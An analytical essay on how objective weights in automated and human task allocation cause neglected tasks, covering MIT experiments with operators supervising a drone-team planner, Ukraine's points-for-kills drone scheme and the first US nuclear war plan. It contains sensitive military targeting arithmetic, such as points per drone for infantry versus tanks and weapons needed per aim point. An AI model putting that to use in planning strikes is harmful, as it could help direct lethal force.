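A neglected task can also go unnoticed when a team gives equal attention to every part of its work. Dahlquist, Saradagi and Nikolakopoulos simulated two ground robots that collected items from three stations and delivered them. When the only penalty was on queue length, the queues evened out, but some items waited far longer than average.

Items at one station have the same pickup point and queue penalty but different destinations, so the robot's travel distance probably decides which item goes first. The robot can then keep taking new items with closer destinations ahead of an item with a distant one.

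Adding a penalty for waiting time shortened the longest waits without changing the average wait, but it made the queues less equal. With the waiting penalty alone, the queues were unbalanced but waiting times varied less.

The simulation's limit on the number of items in the system explains the unchanged average. New items would have arrived at about 21 a minute, so each robot would have needed to make a delivery every six seconds to keep up. The simulation allowed at most 40 items in the system and blocked any more. If the system stays full, the average wait is 40 divided by the number of deliveries per minute, whatever order the robots choose. Blocked items never joined a queue, so they do not count towards any waiting time.

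Worst idleness, the measure for simulated patrols, avoids this gap because every cell stays on the map for the whole mission. An allocation study in which tasks can expire or be rejected needs to count those tasks too. Otherwise, a planner can shorten its longest wait by losing the tasks that would have waited longest.

### What the authors chose

The researchers chose the tasks, the weights and the comparison planner in all of these simulations, and the choice of comparison matters as much as the weights. Kopeikin compared a planner that used relays with one that ignored the network and one that stayed within its limits. Without the new software, a commander would probably order one aircraft to act as a relay for the whole mission. Including that option would have made the test harder, and a fixed relay might have done almost as well with a small team and one distant work area. A planner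 that places relays as they become necessary should have a clearer advantage when tasks are scattered and the gap in the network moves.

Schumacher and colleagues compared two settings of the switching bonus but only one formula for the value of search, so their simulation cannot show whether the formula was better than a constant value or a fixed number of searchers.

The researchers also decided which losses to measure. Kopeikin tracked whether the data got through, and Dahlquist and colleagues plotted the wait for every item. In a simulated search, the programmer places the targets and can count the ones that nobody found. A commander in the field who relies on the munitions to find targets can't count the ones they missed, so a weight that makes the munitions abandon the search too early can go uncorrected for much longer.

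## Experiments with operators who supervise an automated planner

An operator who sees each plan before it is carried out can still object that too few vehicles are searching. Researchers at MIT tested how much such an operator helps in experiments published between 2010 and 2013, all on the same simulator.

One operator supervises a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. Their mission is to find moving targets, keep track of the hostile and unidentified ones, and destroy the hostile ones. The vehicles divide the tasks among themselves with the bundle auction. The operator identifies each target, sets its priority, approves every missile launch and decides which tasks go into the plan, but can't assign a task to a particular vehicle.

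The planner regularly proposes a new schedule. A screen compares it with the current one, showing how much ground each would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks each would include. The screen also lists the tasks that have no vehicle, and the operator can drag one into a triangle to request a schedule that includes it. If the planner can't fit the task in, the task pops back out of the triangle in the same way whether the obstacle is time, fuel or a higher-priority task. The operator therefore sees that a task isn't being done, but not whether raising its priority would help.

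The simulator's original score, as Clare and colleagues describe it, rewards the number of assigned tasks, weighted by priority, and penalises time lost in switching between vehicles. It counts search only if the operator marks an area on the map as a search task with its own priority, which the vehicles then bid for. Without such a task, the vehicles search only when they have time to spare before leaving for their next task. Tracking and strike tasks therefore come before search, much as if search had a weight of zero.

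### Nine operators and one who always agreed

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012), 31 people each supervised simulated uncrewed vehicles in three ten-minute sessions. The simulator prompted them to consider a new schedule every 30 seconds in one session, every 45 in another and every 120 in the third. To approximate the planner working alone, one more operator ran 27 sessions, nine at each interval, accepting every schedule and never creating a search task. The participants in the published comparison changed about 30 per cent of the planner's schedules.

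| Measure | Participants compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area covered | up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 |
| Targets found | over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time that found targets stayed tracked | no measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | no difference |

The gap in area closed at 120 seconds because the planner improved on its own. The obedient operator's coverage rose steadily as the replanning interval lengthened. Cummings and colleagues explain that new tracking and strike tasks reach the vehicles only at the next replan, so a longer interval delays those tasks and leaves the vehicles more spare time to search. Unlike the bridge photograph, which the drone missed because each replan recalled it, search was never scheduled in this experiment.

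The replanning interval thus acted like an extra weight on search, although nobody had set one. The number of hostile targets destroyed did not differ significantly between intervals, even though holding back the other tasks would be expected to reduce it. Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, did find a trade-off when operators set the interval themselves. More replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. Most operators changed the interval, and they tended to return to the intervals they preferred, whatever the starting one. An operator who picks a comfortable interval is therefore also changing the balance between tasks, perhaps without knowing it.

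Replanning every 120 seconds could have closed the gap in area searched, with no need for a human supervisor. The gap in targets found is harder to close, because it remained at that interval even though the planner searched about the same area with or without a supervisor. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people were better at judging where to look and when to return to an area already searched, which matters when targets move.

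Part of this advantage comes from a weakness in the planner's search method, which looks only four waypoints ahead and so tends to miss remote, unsearched areas. Clare's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), notes that earlier work had improved the search both with a central algorithm that plans over the whole map and with human help. The operators were therefore making up for the planner's short lookahead as well as for a score that left search out.

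Finding more targets brought no detectable gain in what Cummings and colleagues call the ultimate goal, destroying as many targets as possible. They attribute this to the strike procedure, which followed fixed rules and left people little to improve. The ten-minute sessions may also have been too short for targets found late to matter.

The main weakness of the comparison is that it includes only nine of the 31 participants. A statistical analysis after the sessions grouped people by how they had responded to the prompts, and only these nine had consistently looked at new schedules when asked. Cummings and colleagues left out the other 22, partly because the nine had performed significantly better. The gains of 30 and 50 per cent therefore come from the best third of the group and are weak evidence of what an average supervisor would add.

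The nine also played more video games than average, and none had served in the military, although soldiers are the most likely users of such a system. However, *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

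### Changing the weights during a mission

Adding a search task corrects the plan one area at a time, whereas Clare and colleagues let operators change how the planner scores plans. The score had five goals: covering area, carrying out the operator's own search or loiter tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Selected goals had a weight of 1.0 and unselected ones 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero when unselected, so that the planner would not schedule a strike without permission.

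Of the 30 participants, ten could select any combination of goals, ten could select only one at a time, and ten could not change the original score. Clare and colleagues allowed only "on" or "off" for each goal because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

These weights are extreme. If every goal is measured from 0 to 1 and area coverage is the only one selected, perfect tracking adds 0.05 to the score, so the planner would give up all tracking to gain just over five percentage points of coverage. An operator who can select only one goal has to keep changing it to get a balanced mission.

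Each participant flew two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders stayed the same. In the other, they changed every five minutes: first to search as much area as possible, then to search two particular quadrants, then to track every target closely, and finally to destroy all hostile targets. The orders forbade strikes for the first ten minutes.

The type of interface made no significant difference to the area covered or the number of targets found, tracked or destroyed over the whole mission. With ten people per interface, the experiment could have detected only fairly large differences. The single-goal group did find more targets than either of the other groups in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when finding targets was the top priority. The planner's goal then matched the orders exactly, which helped.

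That group also worked harder to get usable plans, changing the goals 28.3 times per mission on average, or once every 42 seconds, compared with 12.4 times for operators who could combine goals. Clare and colleagues did not count how often the vehicles switched tasks as a result. However, deselecting a goal cuts its weight to a twentieth, and a switching bonus of a few per cent would be too small to keep a vehicle on its task after a change that large. Operators can therefore cause churning that the planner's safeguards won't stop.

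Three people in the single-goal group destroyed a hostile target while the orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. The planner schedules strikes only when the operator has selected that goal, and every launch needs the operator's approval, so each of the three must have both selected the goal and approved the launch. If the interface had made no difference, the chance of all three coming from this group would have been about 3 per cent, and the chance of all three coming from any one group about 9 per cent. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether inexperience, poor training or the design caused the errors, but they suspect that so much interaction made mistakes more likely.

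Participants who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than those who could not, and rated their own performance and confidence higher. Their missions went no better, so an operator's confidence is poor evidence that the plans have improved.

One of these participants, who had more control than anyone in the other two groups, still complained that the planner made "obviously poor decisions" and that they "had to trick it into doing things". Tricking the planner means entering goals or tasks the operator does not want in order to get a plan the operator does want. Unless the operator changes these entries back, the planner will use them at the next replan, when the situation may be different.

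The complaint does not prove that the plans were bad, because participants learned the system in about 45 minutes and did not know all of the planner's limits. Another participant objected that the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle. Those vehicles may have been short of fuel or unable to arrive in time, or the tasks may have counted for too little in the score. The published results do not compare the scores of the wanted and proposed plans, so the reason is unclear.

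### An experiment that counted everyone

Clare's thesis describes a later experiment with 48 participants, each of whom flew two 20-minute missions and could change both the goals and the plans. This time the comparison with an obedient operator included every participant. Participants covered 63.0 per cent of the area on average, 12 per cent more than the obedient operator's 56.2 per cent. The best covered 85.0 per cent. Participants did better than the obedient operator in 80 of the 96 missions and worse in the other 16.

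The conditions differed from those of the 2012 comparison, but 12 per cent is probably a better estimate of what a typical supervisor adds than 30 per cent. The area covered is also an incomplete measure, because the orders changed every five minutes and did not always make search the top priority. In some of the 16 missions with less coverage, the orders may have been followed better.

Clare also reanalyzed the 60 missions from the experiment with the three interfaces. Operators in the group of missions that covered the most area created more search tasks, replanned more often and spent less time on each decision than those in the group that covered the least. They were also less satisfied with the planner's schedules. This fits the idea that people who notice what a plan neglects go on to repair it. However, none of these habits distinguished the missions that found the most targets from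 those that found the fewest.

If dissatisfied operators cover more area, making operators more sceptical should raise coverage. Clare built a computer model of the operator and the planner that predicted a 9 per cent gain, then tested the prediction by assigning participants to three groups. After training, one group read critical comments from earlier users of the system, another read favourable comments and the third read none.

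The groups did not differ significantly in area covered, but they did in mistakes. Participants destroyed a friendly target, or one that their orders protected, in 14 missions, 11 of them flown by the group that had read critical comments. Each person flew two missions, so the 11 may have come from as few as six people. At two points in the mission, this group was also 61 and 46 per cent slower to answer messages than the group that had read favourable comments. Clare thinks the participants who had read critical comments most likely had less attention to spare and missed or misread an order.

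The result was different for people who often played video games, who tended to trust the planner too much. Gamers who had read the critical comments performed 10 per cent better than those who had read the favourable ones. The evidence is weaker because this subgroup was smaller, but it suggests that a warning mainly helps people who would otherwise trust the planner too much.

Giving participants a standard to aim for did not help either. Half of them saw a graph of their coverage against a line that ended at 76.6 per cent, the average of the best earlier missions. For the other half, the line ended at 53.2 per cent. The two groups covered similar amounts of area, but 79 per cent of those with the higher line wrote about pressure or frustration. One participant with the lower line reported switching to tracking once coverage rose above it.

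Operators may also check the planner least when they are busiest. One participant wrote that "if there was a lot happening it was easier to just trust" the planner. In the earlier 60 missions, operators tried to add a task to 17 per cent of the schedules at the start, when they were busy about 60 per cent of the time. After five minutes they tried to add one to about a third of schedules, and by the end they were busy about 30 per cent of the time. Some of this change may have come from operators getting used to the system.

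### Goals the planner does not know about

The MIT experiments mostly measured how well people did on goals that the planner also included, or that a designer could easily have added. A harder test is whether operators notice when a plan conflicts with something only they know. The experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016) came closer to testing this. For each mission, software offered the operator a preferred plan and an alternative. In three missions out of eight, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. The experiment varied how much of its reasoning the software showed.

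People who see the reasoning behind automated advice typically get better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, according to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). But some studies found no benefit, and in others people became too inclined to agree. That risk is greater when the planner's score omits a goal, because an explanation based on that score will omit it too. In the six-drone example, a display could correctly explain why search outscores relay without showing that the strikes on B need the relay.

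Most tests of this kind give people the criteria in advance. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes experiments in which participants checked proposals against set criteria or looked for violations of given constraints. These experiments measure how carefully people check a plan, but not whether they would notice a goal that nobody had written down.

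Recent experiments are narrower still. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), 73 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles in each of 150 missions. Each mission came with a written statement that had no bearing on the right choice, so participants could not correct the software by understanding the mission better. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that recommendations made such choices faster and more accurate, and that extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. These results support giving operators a proposal to react to, but they provide little evidence about cases where every proposal omits something the commander needs, such as a radio relay.

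### Missing goals or added work

Clare and colleagues describe an older experiment that shows why it is hard to judge whether operators improve a plan. Forest and colleagues asked six people to plan missions for several drones before take-off, with instructions to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the time. Some versions of the software let participants change the weights on factors such as risk and distance. The best plans by target value and time came from a version that did not let them change the weights. Participants said afterwards that they had also considered risk and distance, and they preferred the version that gave them the most control.

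The participants made the plans worse if only target value and time mattered, but they may have made them better if a real commander would also have cared about losing drones. The planner's own score can never show that a person supplied a missing goal, because any departure from the optimum lowers it. Operators' satisfaction is biased toward their own changes, since people tend to like plans they have shaped. A fair test needs orders that the experimenters set in advance and leave out of the score.

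The changing orders in the three-interface experiment came close to such a test, with mixed results. People who could point the planner at a single goal followed the order to search more successfully, but three of them broke the order not to strike. In the comparison with the obedient operator, people made up for the neglect of search, which the designers had left to spare time. That is good evidence that operators can see and repair a gap that shows on a map as unsearched ground, but a missing radio link may not appear on the screen until a strike fails.

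Operators also had extra work to do, though it was manageable with four vehicles. The nine operators in the 2012 comparison were busy 44 per cent of the time, well below the 70 per cent at which earlier research found that performance drops. Larger teams leave operators less spare time. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of machines, cites field studies by Adams and colleagues (2023) in which one person supervised 100 robots but repeatedly passed the threshold for overload. An overloaded operator could hardly examine every schedule, let alone change three in ten of them.

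## What Ukraine's points for drone strikes show

In Ukraine, people rather than software respond to the weights. Under a government scheme called Army of Drones: Bonus, or e-points, a drone unit films its strikes and uploads the video. Analysts in Kyiv check the footage and credit the unit with a fixed number of points for each confirmed result. The unit spends the points on drones, ground robots or jamming equipment at Brave1 Market, a government online shop. The scheme began as a pilot in August 2024, according to *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025), an opinion article in the news outlet The New Voice of Ukraine.

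The table shows values that journalists reported in late 2025 and early 2026. Most come from a Telegraph article that Low (2026) reposted in *Ukraine's 'Army of Drones' Bonus Drives 31% Monthly Increase In Kills*. The figure for captures comes from the drone news site DroneXL's summary of a Guardian report, and the figure for a damaged tank comes from the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*.

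| Confirmed result | Points |
|---|---|
| Russian soldier wounded | 8 |
| Russian soldier killed | 12 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 |
| Soldier captured with the help of a drone | 120 |

The government now classifies the point values, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (May 2026), so outsiders can no longer check them.

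About 95 per cent of Ukraine's drone units take part in the scheme, according to *Ukraine's “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) cites official figures from August 2026 that, in the shop's first year, units ordered equipment worth $1 billion and more than 400 units received around 500,000 systems. By November the total was over $2 billion, according to *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine's unique 1,800-item weapons store* (Mukhina, 2026), so either orders sped up sharply or the two figures count different things. These figures come from the government, which has an interest in showing that the scheme works.

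### Weights without a solver

Each unit picks its targets within its orders, and no program computes a plan for the whole front. There is therefore no highest-scoring plan to compare with the one a commander wanted, so the definition of an unintended optimum fits only loosely. The points scheme can show whether people shift their effort towards whatever earns points, and what they neglect as a result.

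Competition between units can lead them to mass drones on a target when a central planner would not. Suppose a destroyed tank earns 40 points and a drone destroys it with probability 0.5. One unit has already launched a drone at the tank, and a second unit is deciding whether to launch one too. A second drone raises the army's expected points from 20 to 30, a gain of 10. But the second unit can expect 15 points if each unit is equally likely to get the credit when both drones hit. The extra 5 points come out of the first unit's expected total. The second unit will therefore join the attack even when another target would earn it 12 points and so add more to the army's total.

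The points also affect which units have drones the following month, whereas a planner's score has no effect on the size of its team. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) values the 1.7 million points that National Guard units had accumulated at $195 million, or about $115 a point. At that rate, killing an infantryman earns about $1,400, enough for three or four of the $400 attack drones that DroneXL mentions. A crew earns more drones than it uses if more than about 29 per cent of them get a confirmed kill. Below that rate, its stock shrinks unless it has other supplies. The threshold is within the 20 to 50 per cent range that Borsari gives for the effectiveness of Ukrainian attack drones, so modest differences in skill or equipment could decide which units grow.

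Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who set up the scheme, described this effect to The Guardian as a "self-reinforcing cycle". It is partly deliberate, since the aim is to give the most effective teams more firepower, not to share drones equally, as Kabachynskyi explains in *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model*. Denys N., a pilot whom Shevko interviewed, compared the scheme to football's Premier League, where a club that starts without good equipment never catches up. A pilot from another battalion told Asia Times that newer units would struggle to match better-resourced ones, though he liked the scheme overall.

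Regular supply limits the damage. Shevko writes that in many units only about 20 per cent of the drones come from the scheme, and the rest come from the state and donations. Those other drones give units in quiet sectors, which have few targets to film, a minimum supply. The scheme's share may have changed since 2025, because the shop has grown so much.

### Infantry from 3 points to 12

The best-known change to the weights was in the points for killing an ordinary Russian soldier. The original value was 3 according to Shevko, but 2 according to the Brave1 statement that the BBC quotes. In both accounts, it then rose to 6.

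Sources disagree about when the value reached 12 points. Shevko wrote in June 2025 that it had recently risen to "up to 12 points". Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, a government page, dates the doubling to September 2025. September is more likely for the standard rate. The BBC still gave the value as 6 about three and a half years into the full-scale invasion, which would be around August 2025. Doubling a value of 12 in September would also have made it 24, but reports from 2026 still give 12. The June figure may have been a maximum that applied only in some cases.

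The change matters more than it might seem, because an infantryman takes fewer drones to kill than a tank. Borsari's estimate of 10 to 15 drones for a heavily protected armoured vehicle means that a 40-point tank yields between 2.7 and 4 points per drone. Leaving aside the points for partial damage, a crew that cared only about points would have chosen infantry in these cases:

| Points for an infantryman | Kill rate per drone above which infantry pays better |
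|---|---|
| 3 | 89%, or never if the tank takes only 10 drones |
| 6 | 44 to 67% |
| 12 | 22 to 33% |

If a soldier is worth 3 points, almost any crew would do better attacking the tank, but at 12 points a crew of ordinary skill may do better attacking the soldier. The value of a tank is uncertain, since The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported 8 points in August 2025, while Janes and the Telegraph gave 40. If 8 was correct for a time, nearly every crew would have scored more by attacking infantry.

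The first increase responded to a complaint. Shevko writes that some teams chased armoured vehicles while ignoring infantry who were getting dangerously close, and that a meeting between top drone commanders and the commander-in-chief led to the increase to 6 points. He names no witness for the complaint, but it is plausible because vehicles were a much better choice when infantry earned only 3 points. The later increase followed a change in Russian tactics. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told The Washington Post that Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front and was relying on small infantry groups.

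### Did the higher weight change anything?

According to Digital State UA, Ukraine reported that drones killed over 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025. The President of Ukraine (2026) reported 35,000 "neutralized" in December. Fedorov credits the higher points for the increase. Over 35,000 soldiers were killed or severely wounded in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press, and 35,200 in April, according to The Washington Post.

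These numbers are weak evidence for the effect of the weights. Officials sometimes count only the dead and sometimes the dead and badly wounded together, which could account for some of the rise. Russian losses also tend to climb in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less cover, and Russia was sending more men forward on foot. The number of drones may have grown too. According to the Telegraph, casualties and destroyed weapons together rose by 31 per cent between November and December, at least two months after the infantry points doubled, so something else probably contributed to that increase.

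The official claim that September's total had doubled also needs care, because sources give different baselines. DroneXL writes that it doubled "compared to previous months", but Digital State UA compares it with October 2024, when the scheme was only about two months old. Drone production and the number of participating units both grew in the eleven months between October and September.

A better test would compare each unit's share of strikes aimed at infantry in the weeks before and after the change, and check which targets received fewer strikes. The government could run this test because it records every confirmed strike in its battlefield system, Delta. The records would still omit strikes that crews could not film.

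The evidence is somewhat better for attacks on Russian drone operators. In June 2025 the drone officer Oleksandr Karpiuk complained to Shevko that killing an operator earned 3.2 points, far less than killing an infantryman, although operators were the greater threat. By August the value was 25, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer. Asia Times reports that Russia confirmed an increase in attacks on its drone crews after the scoring changed. Russia has little reason to overstate the scheme's success, but the article does not identify the Russian source.

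In April 2026 the defence ministry announced that a strike on a drone operator would earn twice as many points as one on an infantryman, as Laichter reports. The 2025 values, 25 and 12, were already in about that ratio, so the announcement either restored it after an unpublished change or repeated an existing rule. UNN's *Ministry of Defense doubles "bonuses" for destroying enemy drone operators* reports that the ministry also removed the distance limit on the points reconnaissance teams earn for finding drone crews.

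### Points for work that makes strikes possible

At first the scheme rewarded only confirmed strikes, which left reconnaissance in the same position as the relay in the six-drone example. *It reminds me of football in the yard*, dev.ua's collection of social media replies to Fedorov, includes a self-described soldier's complaint that reconnaissance earned nothing, even though strikes were hard without it. He wrote that once reconnaissance found a target, everything flew there, and some Ukrainian drones had collided and exploded. Nobody has verified his comment, but if it is accurate, it describes massing by crews that compete for credit.

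The government later extended the scheme to several supporting tasks. In September 2025 it added supply runs by ground robots, according to dev.ua's *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program*. By November, units could also earn points for marking a target on a map for another unit to strike, according to DroneXL. This gives the spotter a reason to share the target instead of keeping it to itself.

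Ukraine's Ministry of Defence then added snipers, mobile air-defence groups and army aviation to the points system in March 2026 (*Updated e-Points system*). It also introduced a multiplier for new ways of using uncrewed vehicles, to encourage crews to try methods that might fail at first.

Each addition repairs only one omission, and the ministry adds a task only after someone notices that units are neglecting it or that it matters more than before. On 4 December 2026, for example, the ministry announced that shooting down a jet-powered Russian attack drone would earn five times as many points as shooting down a propeller-driven one. A short-range air-defence crew that cared only about points would now prefer the jet drone whenever the crew's chance of hitting it was more than a fifth of their chance of hitting the slower drone. Whether that is right depends on how much more harm a jet drone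 does. It is too early to know how crews have responded.

### What units can prove

The best-supported distortion comes from the rules for evidence. A crew needs one video from the attack drone as it approaches and another from a second drone that shows the result. The Washington Post confirms that a claim needs at least two videos. Denys N. told Shevko that one of the two is often missing, because the feed cuts out early or the observing drone was busy directing artillery.

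Rostyslav, a soldier in the 411th drone regiment, told Shevko that his unit flew 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines on missions that "don't count" because nobody could confirm the results. This is one man's account, but the problem follows from the rule. If two missions are equally useful but one is half as likely to produce a video, that one has half the expected points. Crews can therefore raise their totals by working close to the front, where a second drone can watch, or by keeping that drone on the target when the artillery needs it more.

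Planners have the same difficulty with anything they cannot observe, such as the targets that Schumacher's munitions never found. Unlike a planner, which uses whatever information it has, a crew can also choose what to film.

Two other allegations have thinner support, because the BBC attributes both to a single soldier, Dymytro. He said that units dispute credit for kills and attack Russian vehicles that are already out of action. The BBC had contacted more than a dozen units, and several soldiers praised the scheme. A second strike can be sensible, since crews can recover and repair a damaged tank, but the points system does not distinguish such a strike from a pointless one on a wreck.

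Shevko also writes that some units withhold intelligence from their neighbours and move drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, leaving positions exposed. He gives no source for either claim. A few social media users in the dev.ua article also say that units share less information than before, but their claims can't be checked. Shevko quotes Oleksiy T., a software developer, who worries that a quiet sector may get too few supplies before it is attacked next.

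### The argument over strikes in depth

Early in 2026, Ukrainian officers argued in public about whether the points had drawn drones away from targets far behind the front. Gusiev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* summarises the dispute. Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a company in a Ukrainian drone brigade, wrote that the points for infantry had given units the wrong incentives. He argued that crews were killing soldiers at the front while almost nobody attacked Russian supply lines 10 to 40 kilometres back.

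Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, replied that the army corps his units support all ask for strikes on infantry. His units struck at an average depth of 1.44 kilometres and covered less than a third of the front. He said they would need to triple in size before they could strike deeper.

Brovdi also gave a rare comparison of intended and actual allocation. His plan called for infantry to make up 30 per cent of targets, and the actual share was 39 per cent. The excess is consistent with massing but does not prove it, because the figures count targets struck, not drones sent, and infantry may have been easier to find. It also does not show that points were the cause, given what Brovdi says about the corps commanders.

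Karpiuk agreed with O'Leary's main point but thought the remedy would be harder, because Russian jamming on the two most common video frequencies stopped most Ukrainian attack drones from reaching the rear, and Russian crews shot down reconnaissance drones within 15 to 20 minutes. If so, extra points for deep strikes would achieve little until units had drones that could get through.

Russian tactics may also explain part of the focus on infantry. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* describes how Russian soldiers infiltrate in groups of two to five, which leads Ukrainian reconnaissance to search the ground directly in front of its own lines. Ukrainian crews would have to deal with these groups regardless of the points.

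As a remedy, O'Leary proposed assigning each depth to a different branch of the armed forces. Russia had tried something similar in the summer of 2025, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026). One Russian army divided the area beyond the front into zones. Its zone from 5 to 10 kilometres had 293 personnel and an allowance of 560 drones a day, and a specialist organisation called Rubicon handled anything deeper. This reserves a minimum number of drones for each zone, even when infantry at the front are assigned a high value. It can also waste drones when a zone has few targets. O'Leary considers Russian strikes on Ukrainian supply lines effective, but the zones may not be the reason.

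Ukraine chose to change the weights instead. *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*, published by hi-tech.ua, reported that the defence ministry planned to make points depend on the range of a strike. By June 2026, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought that newer rewards were sending units after harder targets, including trucks more than 100 kilometres from the front. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, agreed. Business Insider interviewed both for an article that Low (2026) reposted in *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets*. Neither gave figures, and Stepanenko also credited new drones and better planning, which might have increased deep strikes without any change in the points.

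### The case for the scheme

Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blames "selfish commanders" when units hoard information or chase credit, and says such commanders are a minority. He told Shevko about a joint operation that destroyed three vehicles, after which his unit and a National Guard brigade each insisted that the other take the points. Commanders competed for status and supplies before the scheme existed, which gives his argument some support. But points that buy drones make selfishness more rewarding, and even a slightly selfish commander may respond to that incentive.

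DroneXL reports that another commander, Andriy Poltoratskyi, said that when Russian forces attack, "the competition stops and everybody works together". People can drop the score when they see that it no longer fits, whereas a planner with fixed weights keeps maximising it until someone changes the weights. Crews have less reason to stop competing when a sector slowly loses its reconnaissance drones, because that is not an obvious emergency like an assault.

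Supporters also point out that the scheme is meant to steer effort. Fedorov told the BBC that when officials change the values, "we can see how motivation changes". If commanders want more infantry killed, and units kill more infantry but destroy fewer tanks, the scheme has worked. Ma (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses business principles to maximize Russia's casualties and economic costs* that two RAND researchers, Gian Gentile and Andrew Radin, treat the points as part of a deliberate strategy of attrition. Fedorov's war plan set targets of 50,000 Russian soldiers killed each month and 200 for every square kilometre Russia took.

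On that view, Ukraine's leaders may have knowingly risked some neglect of deep targets. Michael Kofman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Washington Post that killing infantry alone would not win the war, and that Ukraine was working to expand its strikes in depth. The later plan to reward range suggests that the ministry also wanted a different balance, but it does not show whether the earlier balance was a mistake or suited an earlier stage of the war.

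Independent analysts have not settled how much harm the points do. *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) argues that units may prefer high-scoring targets even when those targets matter little or another team is already attacking them, and that units may send several drones at one target to climb the rankings. The article links these risks to Goodhart's law but does not measure how often they occur. It recommends treating every change in the points as a strategic decision and debating it openly, which is harder now that the values are secret.

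### Fielded swarm software

Most of the evidence about the points comes from complaints by soldiers and commanders, who can see what their units have stopped doing. Swarm software leaves comparable evidence only if someone logs the tasks that got no vehicle and publishes the log, which militaries rarely do. A lack of public reports of allocation failures in fielded swarms would therefore reveal little about how often they happen. The public might learn of a collision or a strike on the wrong target, but probably not of a search area that no vehicle covered.

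Ukrainian officials told Euromaidan Press that they are using strike records from the points scheme to train artificial intelligence models. Records of confirmed strikes leave out missions that nobody could film. Software that learns from them which targets are worth attacking could undervalue the deep targets that crews have had trouble confirming, unless developers add data on the missing missions.

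## Records from nuclear targeting, ambulances and computer schedulers

Governments sometimes reveal how they allocated weapons to targets, usually decades later. One of the best-documented cases is SIOP-62, the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, which combined the nuclear forces of the US Air Force, Navy and Army into one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. A staff at the Omaha headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, wrote the plan in 1960, and it took effect in April 1961. Nobody carried it out, so the records show how the planners assigned weapons but not what the attack would have achieved.

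### Required probabilities in the first US nuclear war plan

The planners cut a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations, which they covered with 1,060 aim points. They then added weapons to each aim point "until the desired assurance was obtained", according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing for President Kennedy. Assurance meant the probability that at least one weapon would reach the point of release. President Eisenhower had approved a minimum of 75 per cent, but the plan averaged 85 per cent, according to the Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964).

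Some targets had stricter requirements. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes a 95 per cent assurance of destroying those that directly threatened the United States. It also cites evidence from David Rosenberg's 1983 article "The Origins of Overkill" that planners sought up to 97 per cent for the first 200 aim points.

A required probability is a floor, because it fixes the least number of weapons that a target can get. George Rathjens, a White House scientist who inspected the plan, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens* (1986) that one weapon had perhaps a 50 to 70 per cent chance of getting through. If weapons fail independently, the floor requires these numbers:

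| Chance that one weapon gets through | Weapons for 75% | Weapons for 90% | Weapons for 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 60% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In Omaha, Rathjens used an atlas to pick the Soviet city that looked most like Hiroshima. The plan assigned it four weapons, one about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and the others over a megaton each. In total, the plan assigned 3,267 weapons to 1,060 aim points, about three per point.

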